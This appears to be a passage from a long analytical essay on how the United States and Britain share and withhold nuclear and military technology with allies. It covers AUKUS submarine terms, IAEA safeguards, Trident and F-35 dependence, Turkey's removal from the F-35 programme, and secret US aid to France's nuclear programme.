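Even an Australian engineer with a high security clearance may read an American reactor manual only after the Australian Submarine Agency separately decides that the engineer needs the information for official duties and poses no undue risk. Australia has created its own marking for the most sensitive reactor data, SOUTHERN APEX, to match America's Restricted Data and Britain's ATOMIC. If someone loses a document, Australia must investigate immediately and tell its partners what it finds.

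The supplier can also restrict who sees its information inside Australia by naming the categories of people allowed access, and it can ask for reports on where the information has gone. An Australian shipyard could not show American data to a British engineer on its own staff without written consent from a partner government.

The supplier also owns inventions made using its data. If an Australian technician used American data to design a quieter pump mounting, Australia would have to assign the worldwide rights to the United States, though it could use the invention freely for government purposes. The 1958 agreement generally required Britain to give up only the rights within the United States.

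Australia also bears almost all the nuclear risk. If a fault in a British-built reactor caused a radiation leak in Adelaide, Australia would have to cover the claims against Britain, even if the fault lay in the design. Neither supplier guarantees that its equipment is suitable, although both intend to apply the same quality checks they use for their own submarines. The main exception is for submarines that have served in the US Navy, for which Australia's liability begins only at the transfer. This exception applies to all three Virginia-class submarines Australia plans to buy, since it now plans to buy only used ones.

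Australia must store and dispose of the spent fuel and all other radioactive waste from the submarines. It may not reprocess the fuel, so it cannot separate the remaining uranium for another use. The United States Studies Centre expects a used Virginia-class submarine to have about 23 years of service left when Australia gets it, so Australia could need a storage site for the first retired reactor in the mid-2050s.

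If Australia left the treaty, its obligations on liability, waste, enrichment and secrecy would still apply to anything already transferred. If it fell out with the United States, it could lose future supplies and still be bound by those obligations for the reactors it already had.

### Why a welded unit gives use without the means of production

Inside the power unit, uranium atoms split and heat pressurized water. That water heats a separate circuit to make steam, which drives turbines that turn the propeller and generate electricity. The crew controls the reaction, monitors temperatures and pressures, and maintains the surrounding machinery without opening the unit or handling the fuel.

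Making reactor fuel requires different skills from operating a reactor. Suppose that in 2050 Australia wanted one more submarine and its partners refused to supply the reactor. Australia has plenty of uranium in the ground, but it would need an enrichment plant, a factory to form the uranium into fuel elements that can survive decades of heat and radiation, and physicists to design a core that fits the existing reactor plant. Running eight submarines for years would teach Australians a lot about pumps, shielding and safety, but very little about enrichment, fuel fabrication or core design.

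The restriction is partly legal and partly practical. The treaty bans sharing information about enrichment and reprocessing, but not about reactor design, so Britain and the United States could lawfully explain a good deal about the core. The ban on Australian enrichment covers only uranium for submarines and material that came through AUKUS, so an Australian company could in principle enrich Australian uranium for power stations. That would lower the practical barrier, and the suppliers would have to rely more on Australia's promise.

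American and British submarines use weapons-grade uranium, which a bomb maker would not need to enrich further. Supplying the reactors as welded units keeps Australia from learning to produce this material but still places a large amount of it under Australian control.

To get at the uranium in a used Virginia-class submarine, Australia would have to dock the submarine, cut open the hull, remove an intensely radioactive reactor and cut into it behind heavy shielding. It would then need a chemical plant to separate the uranium from the zirconium and the waste, and a workshop to turn it into metal for a weapon. Australia has no reprocessing plant, and these steps would be hard to hide from the American and British personnel who will work at its submarine base.

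New power units for the SSN-AUKUS pose a greater risk before they first run, because their fuel is then only weakly radioactive and people could handle it without heavy shielding. Each unit will have to wait at or near the Adelaide shipyard until the builders install it and start it up. Inspectors and guards have the most reason to watch it during those months.

### Inspecting fuel that inspectors cannot see

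The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its inspectors normally count and measure the material, seal its containers and return later to check for changes. This routine does not work for naval fuel, because the fuel is inside a submarine whose design is secret and which can stay underwater for months.

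Article 14 of Australia's 1974 safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency lets Australia remove nuclear material from normal inspection while using it for a military purpose other than weapons, such as submarine propulsion. Australia must tell the agency how much of this material it has and promise not to make explosives with it. Normal inspection resumes when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency may not demand secret information about the military activity. No state had concluded such an arrangement with the agency when the AUKUS partners signed their treaty, so the negotiators had no precedent.

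The treaty requires the arrangement to be in place before any nuclear material reaches Australia, which in practice means before the first submarine arrives in 2032. Australia must consult Britain and the United States during the talks, and all three must agree that the result protects their secrets and does not unduly hamper the submarines' operation. The suppliers can therefore block a deal that Australia and the agency both support.

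The AUKUS partners say they want the International Atomic Energy Agency to be able to confirm, throughout the submarines' lives, that nobody has diverted the fuel or misused a nuclear facility, and that Australia has no undeclared nuclear activity. But they have also agreed to keep classified reactor information from the agency's inspectors.

A system could meet both aims by monitoring the unit instead of the fuel. Inspectors could record each unit when it arrived, attach seals or other devices that would reveal any attempt to open it, and check them whenever the submarine returned to port. They could also search the rest of Australia for a reprocessing plant, since nobody could use the fuel in a weapon without one or something like it. The system's weak point is that if inspectors cannot measure the uranium in a new unit, they have to accept the supplier's declaration of the amount. Britain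 and the United States have little reason to help Australia cheat, but an inspectorate that treats all states alike would prefer not to depend on that.

If the agency stopped applying safeguards, the three governments would have to set up equivalent checks themselves. This would preserve some control over the fuel, but other countries would have to trust the suppliers to inspect their own customer.

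### China's objections and the problem of precedent

China argues that two nuclear-weapon states are violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty by giving weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons. The AUKUS governments reply that the treaty bans nuclear weapons and help in making them, but not naval reactors. Their reading fits the text better, because Article 14 would have little purpose if every military use of nuclear material were illegal. China can answer that the drafters never expected anyone to transfer so much bomb-usable material under that article, though this argument relies more on the treaty's purpose than on its wording.

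China has also argued that Australia and the agency's staff should not settle the inspection arrangement between themselves, because it affects every member. Australia answers that its own agreement with the agency gives it the right to negotiate one. China has a military interest in the outcome, since the submarines would probably operate against its navy in a war. That interest is a reason to examine China's legal claims carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong.

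Many nonproliferation specialists worry less about Australia than about the next country to use Article 14. A government that wanted a bomb could announce a submarine programme, enrich uranium to weapons grade and withdraw it from normal inspection under the same clause. It could then legally explain having the material until shortly before it built a weapon. Brazil, which already enriches uranium, has been working on a nuclear-powered submarine for years, so the IAEA may soon have to consider the case of a country that makes its own submarine fuel.

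Supporters of AUKUS reply that the partners have set a demanding example. Australia will buy sealed units, make no naval fuel and accept the agency's strictest inspection rules elsewhere on its territory. This reply is convincing about Australia but weaker on precedent, because Article 14 requires none of these conditions, and another government could cite the Australian case while refusing them. If Australia's arrangement is strict, the agency could cite it as a model, but it could not compel a later applicant to accept the same terms.

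Some specialists would prefer submarines that run on low-enriched uranium, as France's do, because nobody could use that fuel in a bomb without enriching it further. But French submarines need refuelling, so the owner has to open the reactor and handle fuel several times during the vessel's life. American and British reactors can stay sealed because their fuel is highly enriched. Low-enriched fuel would reduce the danger from each reactor, but the recipient would handle fuel more often and need fresh supplies. Both risks are small for a country as unlikely to seek a bomb as Australia, and availability mattered more in the choice of an existing American submarine.

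### Boats, dates and costs in late 2026

After a Pentagon review of the programme, the three defence ministers met in December 2025 and promised to move "full steam ahead" (Australian Department of Defence, *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting*, 2025). In May 2026 they changed the plan, and Australia will now take three used Virginia-class submarines and no new ones (Australian Submarine Agency, *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore*, 2026).

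| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 2027 | American submarines start rotating through HMAS Stirling, a naval base near Perth |
| 2032, 2035 and 2038 | Australia receives its three used Virginias |
| 2041 and 2044 | Australia may buy two new Virginias, if it needs them |
| Early 2040s | Australia receives the first of five SSN-AUKUS submarines |

The ministers said that buying one version would simplify training, spare parts and maintenance. Buying one version will also shorten the fleet's life, leaving Australia less time to wait if the SSN-AUKUS runs late. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, calculated that the third Virginia might retire around 2061, ten years earlier than a new one would.

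The change may help American shipyards, which are behind schedule. They complete about 1.2 or 1.3 Virginia-class submarines a year, while the US Navy estimates that it needs 2.33 to meet its own requirements and Australia's. Selling used submarines does not close that gap, since the navy still has to replace each one it sells.

The first stage is under way. Four American submarines will rotate through Stirling, with US Navy staff arriving in 2026 to prepare, according to Space War's *US submarine group to arrive in Australia this year*. The submarines will remain under American command. In October the Pentagon chose the USS Colorado to go first, Ceder reports in *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West* (2026). Two days later Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said his country was on course to get its own submarines in the early 2030s (The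 Jakarta Post's *AUKUS on track for Australia subs in early 2030s, Marles says*, 2026).

The whole programme could cost up to $235 billion over 30 years, according to government forecasts cited in Arab News' *Australia to receive used submarines from US in ‘streamlined’ AUKUS deal* (2026). Australia plans to spend up to A$8 billion at Stirling. It has initially committed A$12 billion to a maintenance and defence precinct at nearby Henderson and A$3.9 billion to the South Australian yard that will build the SSN-AUKUS. Britain committed £6 billion in 2025. Much of the Australian money therefore goes into docks and yards years before the first reactor arrives, and Australia could not easily recover it if the sale fell through.

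### Sharing without a licence

Pillar II, the second part of AUKUS, covers other advanced military technology, including undersea drones and artificial intelligence. The main obstacle to sharing this technology was the American licensing system for arms exports. An American company that wanted to send an Australian partner the drawings for a drone part normally had to apply to the State Department and wait.

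Since September 2024 the department has exempted most such trade among the three countries from licensing. The companies or agencies on both sides must be authorised users, and the item must not be on a list of excluded technologies. If the Australian partner is authorised, the American company can send the drawings for the drone part without a licence. It must still apply for one if the part includes an excluded technology, such as certain missile components. Passing the item on to a company outside the approved group also still requires permission.

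Under the exemption, officials decide in advance which companies to trust and which technologies to exclude, and everything else can move without the export-by-export review that licensing requires. The exemption helps less as the list of excluded technologies grows, because advanced projects often combine many ordinary parts with a few sensitive ones, and one excluded part can delay the whole project.

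In May 2026 the ministers agreed to shorten the list. They also announced the first major Pillar II project, to develop payloads and supporting systems for undersea drones, with deliveries from 2027.

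## What a supplier can still withhold after sharing

A recipient is independent of its supplier only if it can both operate a system without the supplier's consent (independence of use) and keep it working without the supplier's help (independence of upkeep). Britain can fire its nuclear missiles without asking Washington, but it relies on the United States to service them. Similarly, Australian officers will decide where Australia's submarines go, but Australian dockyards will need American and British parts to keep them at sea. Belgium has neither kind of independence over the American bombs at Kleine Brogel, and nor does an ally that uses an AI model running on American computers.

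A supplier that controls the use of a system can stop an ally from using it in the middle of a crisis. If the supplier controls only upkeep, a refusal takes months or years to have its full effect, which gives the ally time to look for another source. The supplier has the most leverage before it delivers anything, as Britain learned in 1962 when the United States cancelled the Skybolt missile that Britain had planned to buy.

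### Skybolt and the bargain at Nassau

By the late 1950s, Soviet air defences were making it harder for British bombers to reach their targets. Britain was developing its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, but a Soviet attack could have destroyed it at its fixed sites before it was launched. In March 1960 Eisenhower agreed to let Macmillan buy Skybolt, an American missile that a bomber could launch from about 1,000 miles away. Macmillan's government cancelled Blue Streak the next month. It also agreed to let American missile submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland as a base.

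The Skybolt terms looked generous to Britain, which would pay for its missiles but not their development, fit its own warheads and decide alone when to fire. But the Americans were still developing Skybolt, mainly for their own air force.

Skybolt's first five test flights failed. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, concluded that the missile cost too much for what it added to the Polaris missiles at sea and the Minuteman missiles in American silos. He and Kennedy decided in November 1962 to cancel it, and on 11 December McNamara told his British counterpart, Peter Thorneycroft, in London. Britain had no other plan for staying a nuclear power once its bombers could no longer reach their targets.

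Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau a week later. Kennedy offered to split the cost of finishing Skybolt, but Macmillan did not want a weapon the Americans had publicly disparaged and asked for Polaris instead. Some American officials wanted to refuse because they hoped Britain would give up its separate force or merge it into the Multilateral Force. Macmillan warned that a refusal could bring down his government and damage the alliance, and Kennedy gave way. Britain promised to assign its Polaris submarines to NATO but kept the right to use them independently when its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

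The two governments signed the Polaris Sales Agreement in April 1963. The United States sold Britain the missiles, the equipment to launch them and continuing technical support, and Britain built the submarines and the warheads. Britain also paid a 5 percent surcharge on the missiles towards their development. The first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968.

Britain got a better weapon than the one it had lost, because submarines are much harder for an enemy to find than airfields. Kennedy sold Britain Polaris to avoid humiliating a close ally, though no contract obliged him to. Britain's alternatives were also worse than in 1960, because it had given up its own missile in the meantime. It has not built a long-range ballistic missile since.

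American plans continued to determine British ones. When the US Navy retired Polaris, Britain had to pay for new rocket motors to keep its own missiles working. In 1980 Britain chose the first version of Trident, the successor to Polaris, but the following year President Ronald Reagan decided to speed up work on a larger version, the D5. Britain switched to the D5 in 1982, partly to avoid being the only country still using a missile the Americans had abandoned.

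### If American support for Trident stopped tomorrow

Britain has four Trident submarines and tries to keep one at sea at all times. It draws its missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy at Kings Bay in Georgia, where American workers service them. British submarines collect the missiles there and take them to Coulport in Scotland, where the Royal Navy fits British warheads.

If Washington ended all support tonight, the British submarine on patrol would still have working missiles. The prime minister's order to fire would reach it through British communications, and the crew would not need an American code. The missile steers by its own instruments and by sighting stars, so switching off the American GPS satellites would not stop it. Problems would appear later, roughly in the order below.

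| Time after the cutoff | What Britain could still do | What would start to fail |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks | Fire the missiles at sea and send out the next submarine | Technical advice and new data from the United States |
| Months to a few years | Patrol with the missiles already in its submarines | Spare parts for the launch and fire-control equipment; servicing of the missiles |
| Several years or more | Maintain the nuclear parts of its warheads at Aldermaston | Warhead parts with a limited life, including American-made ones and those that contain tritium |
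| Decades | Build submarines and warheads | Missiles to put in them, unless Britain had designed its own |

Nobody outside government can date these failures precisely. The Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, estimated in 2014 that the force would probably last months rather than years if the United States withdrew its support completely. That seems pessimistic if it means the missiles would stop working, because a missile does not fail as soon as its service is due. Britain could also stretch its supplies by taking parts from one submarine to repair another, though it would then run fewer patrols. The estimate is more plausible if it refers to how long Britain could keep a submarine on patrol at all times and trust everything on board.

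American control over Trident's upkeep would be nearly useless in a week-long crisis but could be decisive in a dispute lasting several years, because replacing Trident would require Britain to rebuild the missile industry it gave up in 1960.

### What British officials concluded in 1987

*The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* reproduces the conclusions of a memorandum on this dependence that British officials wrote for the defence secretary in September 1987. The officials wanted to know what the United States was obliged to provide and how easily that help "could be withdrawn". They worried about growing dependence in certain "non-operational" parts of the nuclear programme, which fits the view that Britain's weakness lay in upkeep.

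They were fairly confident about the missiles, because the Polaris Sales Agreement, which by then also covered Trident, bound the United States as firmly as Britain could reasonably expect. They were less sure about the exchange of warhead information under the MDA, which they thought depended heavily on an American "assessment of UK credibility".

The memorandum cited a precedent. It says that between 1963 and 1971, when Britain had halted nuclear testing, the United States "withdrew support from all but basic technology matters". The dates are imprecise, since Britain tested devices in Nevada in 1964 and 1965, but they roughly match a former official's recollection that presidents gave no new authorisations for several years from 1965. In both accounts, the United States cut its help sharply without leaving or breaking the treaty.

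The memorandum shows that British officials took the risk of a cutoff seriously even under Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, whose governments were unusually close, but not that anyone in Washington was considering one. *The Shifting Dynamics* argues that the exchange now depends more on politics than on Britain's technical standing, and suggests that the 2024 amendment may have been partly a precaution against a second Trump presidency. Making the treaty permanent keeps it from lapsing but would not rule out a quiet reduction like the one in the 1960s.

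### Flying the F-35 without its source code

The F-35 fighter raised the same problem with software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into the program that runs on the aircraft. A country with only the finished program can fly the aircraft, but it needs the source code to change how the radar or the weapons system works.

Britain put about $2 billion into developing the F-35, more than any other foreign partner. In 2005 British ministers began to fear that American export rules would keep Britain from repairing or upgrading the aircraft on its own. They demanded the ability to do so, which they called operational sovereignty. In March 2006 Paul Drayson, the minister responsible for buying Britain's military equipment, told a US Senate committee that Britain could not buy the F-35 without the technology this required.

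That May, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the aircraft. In December Drayson signed the agreement on producing and supporting it, saying that he had the assurances he needed. But in 2009 an American official in the programme told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code, and that the United States would distribute the upgrades itself. Britain had been promised the ability to upgrade the aircraft, but the United States kept control of the software needed to do so.

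Partners got some control over the data the software uses. Each F-35 carries a library of radar signals and other signatures, which it compares with what its sensors detect. If Russia introduced a new radar, British programmers could add its signal to the library so that British pilots would see the right warning. The programmers work with Australian colleagues in a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, using American tools. But if a fault in the aircraft's software made it misread the radar, Britain would have to wait for the United States to fix it.

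In 2025 some Europeans feared that Washington could disable their F-35s remotely, and the Pentagon's programme office replied that the aircraft had no "kill switch". That may well be true, but partners also depend on a worldwide pool of spare parts that the office manages. If Washington cut off those parts, an ally could still fly its F-35s the next day, but fewer would be fit to fly each month.

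### Why Turkey lost its aircraft

Turkey joined the F-35 programme as a partner and planned to buy about 100 aircraft. Its factories made more than 900 of the parts. Turkey also bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system, and received the first deliveries in July 2019. American officials feared that the S-400 would record how the F-35 appeared on its radars, and that Russian technicians working on the system could use the data to help Russia detect the aircraft.

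The White House removed Turkey from the programme within a week of the first S-400 delivery. The aircraft already built for Turkey were still in the United States, where Turkish pilots had been training on them, so Washington kept them there. If 100 aircraft had already been at Turkish bases, Washington could have refused parts and software, but Turkey could still have flown the aircraft for some time and let Russians examine them.

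Turkey lost its place in the F-35 program even though it made parts for the aircraft. The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on moving the work elsewhere, and it kept buying Turkish parts for a time while it found new suppliers. Mutual dependence made the separation slower and more expensive, but the United States accepted this to protect the F-35's secrets. Turkey had received repeated warnings before the delivery, however, so the case gives little reason to think that the United States would remove an ally without serious provocation.

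### The certification before Australia gets a submarine

The 2024 AUKUS treaty permits the submarine sales but does not require them. Congress authorised them separately in December 2023, in a law now in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The law allows the president to sell Australia two Virginia-class submarines from the US Navy's fleet and one more within twenty years. Any further sale needs a new law, including sales under Australia's options for 2041 and 2044.

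At least 270 days before a transfer, the president must certify four things to Congress:

- The transfer will not degrade American undersea capabilities, is consistent with American foreign policy and security interests, and furthers AUKUS.
- The United States is investing enough in building and maintaining submarines to meet its own military needs and the conditions of the sale.
- Australia has provided appropriate money and support for the extra capacity.
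- Australia can host and fully operate the submarines.

Australia can do most of what the last two conditions require, but it has no control over the others. The law does not define "degrade". Selling a submarine from the fleet makes the fleet smaller, so a strict official could refuse to certify any sale. A more generous one could count the benefits of the Australian base and find no overall loss. On production, the law requires only that the United States be investing enough, so an administration could certify this while the shipyards were still behind schedule.

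President Biden delegated the certification to the defence secretary in July 2024, and the authority to make the transfer to the secretary of state that December. A later president could take back either power. The wording seems to require a certification for each submarine. If the planned dates of 2032, 2035 and 2038 hold, those decisions would fall in three future presidential terms.

The law exempts these sales from the usual congressional review of arms exports, and from a certification that the head of the US Navy would otherwise have to give. Congress does not have to vote for a sale, but it could still block one by changing the law. Kampmark (2026) therefore overstates Congress's formal role in *The dooming of AUKUS* by writing that Congress has "the last say" on the transfers.

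### Can American shipyards spare three submarines?

The first certification will be hardest to make if the US Navy is short of submarines at the time. The navy had 49 attack submarines at the start of the 2026 financial year and wants 66, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026). It expects to have 47 in 2030, the low point of its plan, and about 50 by 2032, when Australia is due to receive its first. Those forecasts do not subtract the submarines for Australia.

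Production of Virginia-class submarines has fallen short of the required 2.33 a year. The yards built close to 1.9 a year for about three years, but the rate fell to 1.13 by the end of 2024. Labs (2026) of the Congressional Budget Office told Congress that a navy review in early 2024 found Virginias running 24 to 36 months late. Only two American shipyards can build nuclear-powered ships. About 70 percent of the critical suppliers for submarines are the only source of what they make, so money alone cannot quickly fix a shortage of their parts.

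Faster repairs might help sooner than new construction. In 2024, 16 of the navy's 47 attack submarines, about 34 percent, were in major maintenance. The navy's goal is 20 percent. Meeting it would have put six or seven more submarines back in service, twice as many as Australia plans to buy. But the repair yards are short of workers and space, so the navy cannot count on reaching the goal by 2032.

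The Congressional Budget Office concluded in November 2026 that the sales could leave the US Navy with a smaller attack submarine force through 2060. Reuters' *Australia Criticizes US Congressional Budget Office Over AUKUS Comments* (2026) quotes Marles as saying "They are wrong" and arguing that American production was "absolutely increasing". He may be right that production is increasing, but it can rise for several years and still fall short of 2.33 submarines a year.

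### The Pentagon's review and what officials said afterwards

The Pentagon began reviewing AUKUS in June 2025, reportedly because officials feared that the submarine sales would leave the United States with too few (Just Security). Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defence for policy, ran the review. He had complained that AUKUS would not produce more submarines for 10 to 20 years, well after the current decade, which he considered the most dangerous period.

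The Pentagon endorsed the pact that December, citing guidance from President Trump (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Endorses Aukus Security Pact After Five-Month Review*, 2025). According to Greene's *Pentagon AUKUS report*, the review also affirmed the timeline, but the Pentagon did not publish the details. The Congressional Research Service quotes a press report that officials had to rewrite the first version to match Trump's enthusiasm. If that is true, the endorsement is better evidence of Trump's preference than of whether the navy can spare the submarines, and another president could decide differently on the same facts.

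Colby spoke more warmly in November 2026, calling the review the "best thing" for the pact. He also described AUKUS as a practical arrangement involving "the eventual sale of our crown jewels". The same month an admiral said AUKUS was on track and in some respects "ahead of schedule", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But the submarines that rotate through Western Australia will stay under American command, so progress at the base is little indication of whether the United States will hand over a submarine in 2032.

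### Is Australia buying dependence?

Australian critics argue that their country is paying now for submarines that a foreign government can later decide not to deliver. An independent inquiry led by Peter Garrett, a former minister, and Chris Barrie, a former head of the Australian Defence Force, called the deal the most expensive, riskiest and least scrutinised defence decision an Australian government had ever made. China Military Online, which belongs to the Chinese military and has an obvious interest in publicising the findings, reported them in *Is AUKUS a "scam" orchestrated by the US and the UK?* (2026). The article puts Australian payments to American and British shipyards so far at about A$10 billion. Critics also object to the switch to used submarines. The Nightly's *Pentagon supremo and AUKUS sceptic Elbridge Colby delivers blunt message* reported that David Shoebridge, a Greens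 senator, accused Washington of "refusing to ever hand over a new Virginia submarine".

After delivery, Australia would still depend on the United States for spare parts, software and engineers. It could send a submarine to sea without an American code, and the sealed reactor would not need refuelling. The United States Studies Centre found that about 70 percent of defence trade among the partners qualifies for exemptions from export licences, but that many of the technologies most relevant to AUKUS do not. If Australia stayed out of an American war over Taiwan, Washington could slow repairs to the submarines afterwards, although it could not order them into combat.

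Supporters reply that the United States would also lose by withdrawing. CSIS's *The AUKUS Inflection* argues that a successful AUKUS would strengthen American industry, support close allies and help deter China. Australia is contributing $3 billion to American submarine yards and suppliers, and the base near Perth will let American submarines operate closer to Asia. Cancelling the sale could put that access at risk and make other allies doubt American promises.

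This reply is convincing about the partnership as a whole but weaker on the submarines. The Congressional Research Service describes an alternative in which the United States would build up to eight more Virginia-class submarines, keep them in its own navy and operate them from Australia. Washington would have the base and control every submarine, while Australia would have paid for much of the infrastructure without getting any submarines of its own. Australia could threaten to close the base, but that would also send away the American submarines it relied on for defence.

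## Allies that were refused, and the secret help to France

France had the same main enemy as Britain, belonged to the same alliance and tested an atomic bomb in February 1960, yet three American presidents refused to help it design nuclear weapons. Canada and South Korea wanted submarine reactors rather than bombs, but also met resistance in Washington. All three countries shared many of Britain's or Australia's qualifications, so their cases help show which ones mattered.

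### Why France got so little

From the mid-1950s, American officials expected France to become the fourth nuclear power. Eisenhower understood that the French wanted to rely less on American protection and was willing to help them, but the Atomic Energy Act prevented it. Other officials opposed proposals in 1960 to loosen the Act for France, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, an introduction to a collection of declassified American records.

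Many of the objections concerned French policy. President Charles de Gaulle wanted a nuclear force outside American control, and in 1959 he withdrew France's Mediterranean fleet from NATO command. American help would have strengthened an arsenal that France might not use according to NATO's plans. Some officials feared that the arsenal could even "trigger" a nuclear war.

Seed Daily reports that they also feared de Gaulle was starting an arms race that would lead West Germany to seek nuclear weapons. The United States had stationed bombs in West Germany partly to prevent this. If it had given designs to France as well as Britain, it would have struggled to explain why the West Germans should settle for bombs they could not arm.

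Security was another concern because France had a large Communist party, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French atomic energy commission until the government dismissed him in 1950, was a member. But security can hardly have been decisive, since Congress approved the exchange with Britain only eight years after Fuchs confessed to spying.

After the Nassau meeting of December 1962, Kennedy offered to sell France Polaris missiles on terms like Britain's. De Gaulle rejected the offer in January 1963. France had no submarine to carry the missiles and no warhead to fit them, and he did not want to assign his force to NATO. In April 1964 President Johnson's White House issued a directive formalizing the US refusal to help French nuclear forces.

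France did get two limited agreements. In May 1959 the United States agreed to sell it enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor, but not to share the reactor designs that Britain was getting. A 1961 agreement let French forces train to use American weapons that the United States kept for them in West Germany. The United States took those weapons back after de Gaulle pulled France out of NATO's military command in 1966.

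### Nixon's reversal

President Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, and de Gaulle resigned that April. Nixon concluded that the United States could not stop the French programme and should use it as leverage. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, also thought that a more effective French force would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union.

France made its first request in December 1969, according to the National Security Archive's *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*. It asked how to make missiles more reliable, steer them by the stars, and build re-entry vehicles, which protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere. Nixon met the new French president, Georges Pompidou, in Washington in February 1970. Kissinger then told the Pentagon to be guided by Nixon's decision "to be forthcoming".

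American officials argued about the details for another year. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird did not want to share star navigation, because it could make French missiles accurate enough to hit Soviet weapons. Gerard Smith, who ran the American arms control agency, wrote "please don't" to Kissinger because he thought helping France could harm the arms talks with Moscow and relations with West Germany. In March 1971 Nixon approved "minimal aid" for France's existing missiles but not for new ones.

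Under an agreed procedure, the French sent summaries of their technical problems, the Americans replied with advice, and specialists from both countries met to follow up. The French said American experience would help them "save time and money".

Talks on nuclear safety began in June 1972, after American officials won the support of Senator Pastore, by then chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Their instructions allowed them to explain the principles of permissive action links but not the details. They also expected to learn more about the French arsenal from the talks.

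### Telling the French which designs were wrong

In the summer of 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, made two secret visits to the United States. France now wanted help with its next generation of missiles, including multiple warheads and a lighter trigger, the fission stage that sets off a hydrogen bomb. Galley asked for "negative guidance" on the trigger, meaning that French scientists would describe their plans and the Americans would indicate which approaches were wrong. Kissinger told him, "We can critique what you are doing."

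A series of yes-or-no answers can convey a great deal. Suppose French designers had eight possible triggers and could ask questions that each ruled out half of those left. Three answers would leave one design. In principle, twenty answers can pick one possibility out of about a million. Real designers would learn less from each answer, and they would first have to devise a design that worked. But every bad idea they dropped could save them months of work and perhaps a nuclear test. A country without a weapons laboratory would gain little, because it would have no plans to submit.

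France asked for negative guidance and Kissinger was open to it, but the released records do not show that anyone gave it. By the end of 1974, a Pentagon official described Galley's newer requests as "essentially dormant". In August 1975, the next French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, told President Gerald Ford and Kissinger that it would help "if you could tell more to our people negatively". That October, Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt said the White House had promised only to look at the problem.

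The evidence that Americans gave France negative guidance comes mainly from people who took part. Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, interviewed more than 100 former officials for a 1989 article in *Foreign Policy* that first revealed the American help. Giscard also mentioned negative guidance in his 1991 memoirs, as WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* notes. Ullman's sources got some things wrong. They dated the programme to 1973, but Nixon had made the basic decision in 1970. But the released records barely cover Jimmy Carter's presidency, when Ullman thought the collaboration was probably most intense. His interviewees doubted that anyone knew what American scientists told French colleagues over lunch.

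### Was it legal?

Kissinger thought negative guidance did not need Congress's consent, apparently because the Americans would not hand over design information directly. Galley agreed. Under this arrangement, an American physicist could reject a French design without revealing any dimensions or drawings of an American weapon.

This is hard to defend, because even a one-word answer can disclose Restricted Data. If the physicist knew from secret American tests that the French trigger would fail, saying "no" would reveal to the French what those tests had found. Sonnenfeldt took a similar view in 1975, when he told French officials that the Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle. Negative guidance is therefore best understood as a way of sharing design information in small pieces, which made the sharing easier to deny.

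In 1989 the US government insisted that its cooperation with France had been "entirely consistent" with the Act. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reports that this defence relied on the 1961 agreement. Cooperation under that agreement had resumed in 1972, and a 1985 amendment added classified information on the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities. The amendment could justify the safety talks, but it does not obviously cover advice on a warhead trigger, which the 1961 agreement excluded.

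Nixon might have been able to help France lawfully by sending Congress a new agreement like Britain's. By 1970 France had exploded a hydrogen bomb and had its own weapons laboratories, factories and test site, so it could plausibly have passed the substantial progress test. The secrecy probably had more to do with the risk that other allies would ask for the same help. The State Department also worried about the reaction in West Germany and the Soviet Union, and about appearing to undermine the new Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the treaty did not forbid design help to France.

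### What France gave in return

The United States did not ask for direct payment at first. Laird later suggested that France could settle some American financial claims in exchange for more help. But Kissinger told Schlesinger, the defence secretary, in September 1973 that the "real quid pro quo is the basic orientation of French policy". He hoped to use French rivalry with Britain to stop the European Community from uniting against the United States. To keep his leverage, he planned to give Galley only "tid-bits" and make him "drool" for more.

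This had little visible effect on French policy. A month later the Arab-Israeli war set the United States against much of Western Europe, and Kissinger complained that the Europeans had acted "not as friends but as hostile powers". The American defence attaché in Paris warned Galley that French policy was removing the political basis for their military understandings. France did not return to NATO's military command until 2009. The Americans did, however, learn about French weapons, and the French took them to the missile factories near Bordeaux.

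In June 1975 Ford expanded the aid to include hardening missiles against nuclear attack, some technology for multiple warheads, and basic knowledge of how weapon materials behave, but he still excluded Restricted Data. France also wanted an advanced American computer, and a French official was still asking about it that November. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that, after Ullman's article appeared, the French defence ministry confirmed it had received technical help but said its forces did not depend on foreign technology. The ministry's claim of independence is plausible because France had built its first missiles and bombs before the help began.

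### Canada's submarine plan, 1987 to 1989

In June 1987 Canada announced it would spend $8 billion on ten to twelve nuclear-powered attack submarines. They would guard the Arctic against Soviet submarines and patrol the Northwest Passage, which Canada claims as its own waters. The United States rejects that claim, and its navy sent submarines through the passage without asking permission. *Taking a Dive for a Friend* (Brubaker, 1990) describes the decision from the point of view of a Pentagon official who took part in it.

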